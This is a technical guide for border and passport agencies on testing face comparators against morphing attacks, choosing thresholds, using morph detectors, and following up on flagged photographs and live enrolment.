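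An agency should therefore recruit enough people in each group to calculate a separate MMPMR and interval. With 100 people in a group, the rough formula gives a margin of at least six points when comparing P and Q. The agency should also report each group's FMR at the common threshold. If one group has a much higher FMR, its members are also easier to confuse without morphing, and a stricter threshold may help with both problems.

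### New versions of the software

A test result applies to one version of a product. An update may contain a retrained network, which gives every face a new embedding, so the old threshold may produce a different FMR. Even after the tester corrects the threshold, the new version may accept more or fewer morphs than the old one.

The test record should include the software's version number and threshold, how it crops faces and how many frames it compares. Like NIST, the agency should keep its test images from suppliers. It can then run the same images through each update before installing it, and add new types of morph as they appear.

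## What to do with the test result

An agency whose comparator accepts many morphs can replace it, tighten its threshold, or add a morph detector. Only offices that issue documents can also keep morphs out of them. A border agency has to read passports from every country, including those that let applicants supply their own photos.

### Choosing another comparator

A comparator with a lower MMPMR stops more morphs when their makers did not know which comparator would be used. The benefit can be large, without any loss of ordinary accuracy. Based on NIST's 2022 results, an agency that switched from visteam-003 to cybercore-002 would have stopped 15 more of every 100 morphs and rejected fewer honest travellers.

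A careful attacker can reduce this benefit by making dozens of morphs with different accomplices, trying them on freely available networks and submitting the best. Andrews and colleagues found that morphs made to fool one network can also fool others, so keeping a comparator out of attackers' hands is not enough protection. This also limits how much a safer product can help. But LtNet256 still stopped nearly half of the morphs tuned to SENet128, so the choice of comparator matters.

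An agency that buys a comparator less vulnerable to morphing protects only its own border. A wanted person with a morphed passport may still enter through a country with a more vulnerable comparator.

### Moving the threshold

Tightening the threshold requires no new software and works on passports from every country. However, it makes the comparator reject more honest travellers, and how many more depends heavily on the photographs. On the web photographs of the 2019 experiment, moving SENet128 from an FMR of 0.1% to 0.001% raised its FNMR from 17.0% to 47.2%, while the share of landmark morphs it accepted fell from 37.2% to 3.6%. Andrews and colleagues considered much lower thresholds unusable for this reason. On the better portraits in Ibsen and colleagues' study, the same change in FMR made the 100-layer ArcFace reject almost no additional genuine pairs.

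In *Find the Differences* (April 2026), Kelly and colleagues argue that the thresholds now in use inherently make comparators vulnerable. They propose a threshold that guarantees an upper limit on vulnerability, even to unknown types of morph.

A limit of this kind follows from the geometry of the sphere. Let $\mathbf{p}'$ and $\mathbf{q}'$ be the embeddings of two people's live photographs, $\mathbf{m}$ the embedding of their morph and $t$ the threshold angle. The morph succeeds only if it is within $t$ of both. The direct path between two points cannot be longer than a detour through a third, so

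$$\theta(\mathbf{p}',\mathbf{q}')\ \le\ \theta(\mathbf{p}',\mathbf{m})+\theta(\mathbf{m},\mathbf{q}')\ \le\ 2t.$$

Two people can therefore share a morph only if their own live photographs are within $2t$ of each other. The share of morphs that succeed cannot exceed the share of such pairs:

$$\mathrm{MMPMR}(t)\ \le\ \mathrm{FMR}(2t).$$

An operator can cap the MMPMR at 0.1% by halving the usual threshold for an FMR of 0.1%. This cap holds for any morphing method, including ones not yet invented. The usual thresholds offer no such guarantee. At a threshold of 67°, a morph could match two people up to 134° apart, and almost any two people are closer together than that.

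The next table applies the rule to comparators A and B from the earlier invented example, which both reject 5% of mated pairs at their usual thresholds. Comparator C has the same non-mated angles as A, but its mated angles average 25° with a standard deviation of 6°, as they might with recent portraits taken under good conditions. At the usual threshold, C rejects almost no mated pairs.

| Cap on MMPMR | A: threshold | A: FNMR | B: threshold | B: FNMR | C: threshold | C: FNMR |
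|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.8° | 86% | 39.9° | 69% | 41.8° | 0.3% |
| 1% | 39.2° | 91% | 35.7° | 80% | 39.2° | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 37.3° | 93% | 32.6° | 86% | 37.3° | 2.0% |

A and B would turn away most honest travellers even with the loosest cap, but C could use the strictest cap and stay within Frontex's 5% limit. The guarantee is therefore practical only if the comparator places a person's photographs very close together. Photographs of a traveller with a nine-year-old passport may fall well outside the range assumed for C.

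The cap also depends on how attackers choose their accomplices. The figures in the table assume random pairing. If the angle between attacker and accomplice averaged about 75°, with the same 5° spread, the cap for C at 37.3° would rise from 0.1% to about 46%. Restoring it to 0.1% would take a threshold of 29.8°, at which C would reject 21% of mated pairs. An agency should therefore calculate the cap from look-alike pairs. If its gates try several video frames, it should use the closest pair of frames for each pair of people. It also needs the angles, or scores that it can convert into angles, and some commercial products may not supply either.

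A threshold can give good protection without guaranteeing it. The strictest threshold in Apila's study was an angle of about 50°. Doubling it gives 100°, which puts the cap on morph success close to 100%. Yet EdgeFace stopped 86% of the landmark morphs at that setting. An operator who relies on such a result is assuming that future morphs will be no better than the ones in the test.

### Adding a morph detector

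A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph and looks for traces of blending. A passport office can use one on an application photograph when the office has nothing to compare the photograph with. A differential detector also needs a picture known to be genuine, such as the one a border gate takes of the traveller.

Single-image detectors do well on morphs from software they were trained on. Ngan and Grother (2025) report in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance for agencies, that these detectors are often very inaccurate on other types of morphs. Fordham University's *NIST releases article to combat face morph detection* reports that, with a false alarm rate of 1%, single-image detectors can catch up to 100% of morphs, but this can drop to 40% when the software is unfamiliar. Differential detectors caught between 72% and 90% across different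 kinds of morphing software.

*XSA-MAD* (2026) reports that different cameras and capture conditions also make detectors less accurate. Printing and scanning is a particular problem for single-image detectors. *Printed and Scanned* suggests that it smooths away the fine traces these detectors depend on but keeps the broader features that a comparator uses. At an FMR of 1%, comparators accepted 96.2% of digital FaceMorpher morphs and 97.2% after the morphs were printed and scanned at 300 dots per inch.

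Andrews and colleagues predicted this weakness in 2019. They thought a detector trained on that year's morphs might work until 2020 but would probably fail in 2021, because attackers change their methods faster than regulated products can adapt. They suggested training detectors only on genuine photographs, so that anything unusual would raise an alarm, but did not test this.

Differential detectors work better on new types of morph because most of them compare identities instead of relying on traces in the image. In May 2026, Ngan cited a leading one that caught roughly 72% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%, Biometric Update reports. If one in 10,000 travellers at an airport carried a morph, this detector would flag about 100 honest travellers for every 0.72 morphs it caught, so only about one flag in 140 would be correct. The stricter setting in NIST's main results table, three false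 alarms in a thousand, would reduce the 100 false flags to 30 but let more morphs through. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background for now and investigating flagged cases afterwards.

A passport office can choose a false alarm rate based on how many applications its staff can investigate. If it receives 5,000 a day and can investigate 15, it can handle a false alarm rate of 0.3%. Ngan and Grother recommend this kind of calculation where fraud is rare, and a lower detection threshold, with more false alarms, where the risk is higher. This choice is difficult because nobody knows how common morphs are.

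Adding a detector to a gate also increases the total number of rejections. Ngan and Grother mention that an agency could compensate by making the comparator slightly less strict, but it would then accept more impostors. That could undo part of the detector's benefit. If a detector caught 72% of the landmark morphs that got past SENet256 in the 2019 experiment, 12.3% of all the morphs would still succeed at an FMR of 0.1%, and 20.7% at an FMR of 1%.

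Even the 12.3% may be too low, because it assumes that the detector works as well on the morphs that the comparator accepts as on the rest. Many differential detectors use a face comparator's embeddings, so the two may fail on the same images. If a comparator accepts 34% of morphs and a detector misses 28%, the share that gets past both could be anything from 0% to 28%. To find the actual share, the tester has to run both on the same morphs.

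### Differential detection and face comparison

Kelly and colleagues argue that differential morph detection and face comparison are in principle very similar tasks. Both use a document photograph and a live one to decide whether the document shows the person at the gate. A morph usually resembles the live photograph less than a genuine portrait does, so a face comparison system with a strict enough threshold can also detect morphs. Kelly and colleagues support their argument by comparing a face recognition system with two existing morph detectors, and propose using the face recognition systems that agencies already have.

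A recent detector illustrates how close the tasks are. Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki (2026), in *Face Re-morphing*, blend the document photograph with the live one and measure how much closer the blend is to the live photograph than the document was. They expect almost no change for a genuine document and an increase in similarity for a morph. If the document and live photographs are at an angle $\alpha$ and the blend lands exactly halfway between them, the detector's score is

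$$\cos(\alpha/2)-\cos\alpha.$$

The score is 0.17 for a genuine pair 40° apart and 0.33 for a morph at 57°. But it depends only on the angle $\alpha$ and rises with $\alpha$ up to about 151°, so it ranks the pairs as an ordinary comparator would. Any advantage has to come from real blends that don't land at the midpoint. Jin and colleagues report favourable results against existing methods on the AMSL landmark morphs, so real blends may well provide that advantage.

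A better reason to think that detectors can add information is that some of them subtract one embedding from the other and give the whole list of differences to a classifier, while a comparator reduces the same list to one angle. Ibsen and colleagues used a small converter network to show that embeddings contain information about morphs that the usual distance does not capture. So even if detectors and comparators perform the same task, the usual angle may not be the best way to do it. Look-alikes are hard for either method because their morphs lie close to both people, and *Dealing with Subject Similarity in Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2024) addresses this problem.

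Before buying a differential detector, an agency should check how well its comparator rejects morphs on its own. It can tighten the comparator's threshold until the comparator rejects as many additional honest travellers as the detector would flag, then count the morphs that still pass. That number can vary widely between networks. At an FNMR of 1%, the research networks tested accepted between none and about 98% of landmark morphs.

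### Following up a flagged photograph

A flag from a detector is only a reason to investigate. Ngan and Grother advise passport office staff to look for flaws around the irises, nostrils, lips and eyebrows, and to read the data stored in the image file, which sometimes include the name of the editing software. For a renewal, staff can compare the new photograph with all the applicant's earlier ones, using both a comparator and a differential detector. If doubts remain, they should reject the application, keep the photograph as evidence and ask for a new one from a trusted source, taken in person if possible.

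The office can also search its whole database for the face. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022) examined how useful such searches are for detecting morphs in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A*. A genuine renewal photograph should return the applicant's old pictures with very high scores, while a morph should return one or both contributors with scores that are high but lower than usual. Many offices already have the software, but the results depend heavily on the algorithm. A comparator that readily matches a morph to both people is a weakness at the gate but probably helps in this search, so an agency might sensibly choose different products for the two jobs.

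At a border, an officer takes the flagged traveller aside and compares their scars, moles and ears with the passport photograph. The officer also takes a new, high-quality picture. The passport photograph should match this picture better than it matched the one taken at the gate, and the two pictures from that day should match each other best. If the passport photograph's score against the new picture is still far below what is normal for one person, and the passport is only a year or two old, ageing is unlikely to explain the low score and a morph becomes more likely. Some passports also store fingerprints or iris images, which passport offices often collect in person. These are much harder to manipulate, and checking them can confirm who the traveller is.

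### Taking the photograph at the issuing office

The surest defence is to stop applicants from supplying their own photographs. Under attended live enrolment, a member of staff photographs the applicant in person. Some applicants then have to travel a long way, so Ngan and Grother suggest that trained and vetted photographers in town halls or post offices could take the pictures and send them directly to the issuing agency.

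Photo booths and secure phone apps need less staff time but are less trustworthy. A booth has to encrypt the picture, prevent anyone from uploading a different one, and detect when someone holds up a tablet displaying a morph. An app has to detect the same trick and block images an attacker feeds directly into the software.

Many countries still issue passports without supervised live capture, according to *Arc2Morph*. In 2021, Kelly and colleagues named Ireland and Estonia as countries that accepted uploaded photographs. Ngan and Grother suggest that gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries known to use attended live enrolment, which would reduce false alarms. They do not name any such countries, so a border agency would have to compile its own list. The list should include the date each country switched, because live enrolment does not remove morphs already in circulation,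 a point Ngan made in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem*. If passports are valid for ten years, some older, riskier ones will stay in use for up to a decade after a country changes its procedure.

### When the MMPMR should decide a purchase

These defences reduce the number of successful morphs, but the choice of comparator can remain important. Suppose two products have MMPMRs of 60% and 20%, and a detector catches 72% of the morphs that pass either one. The rates fall to 16.8% and 5.6%, so the first product still lets through three times as many. If 100 people a year tried to enter with morphs, the first product would let through about 11 more of them than the second. If live enrolment reduced the attempts to three a year, the difference would be about one person every three years, and an agency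 might reasonably prefer the product that rejected fewer honest travellers.

The MMPMR matters most at gates that read passports from many countries, where the operator has no control over the photographs. A bank or employer that takes every reference picture itself, under supervision, needs it least and can choose a network on ordinary accuracy.

A border agency should compare complete systems, with each candidate running alongside the detector the agency plans to use and at thresholds that give the same overall rate of false rejections. A product with a high MMPMR may do well once its threshold is tighter. Any remaining difference should decide the purchase if it is clearly larger than the sampling error and holds for both look-alikes and several types of morph. If the ranking changes with the type of morph, or every candidate accepts nearly all morphs, the agency will probably gain more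 by spending the money on detection and trained staff. If two products are otherwise equal in accuracy and price, a small but reliable advantage on morphs is enough to choose between them.
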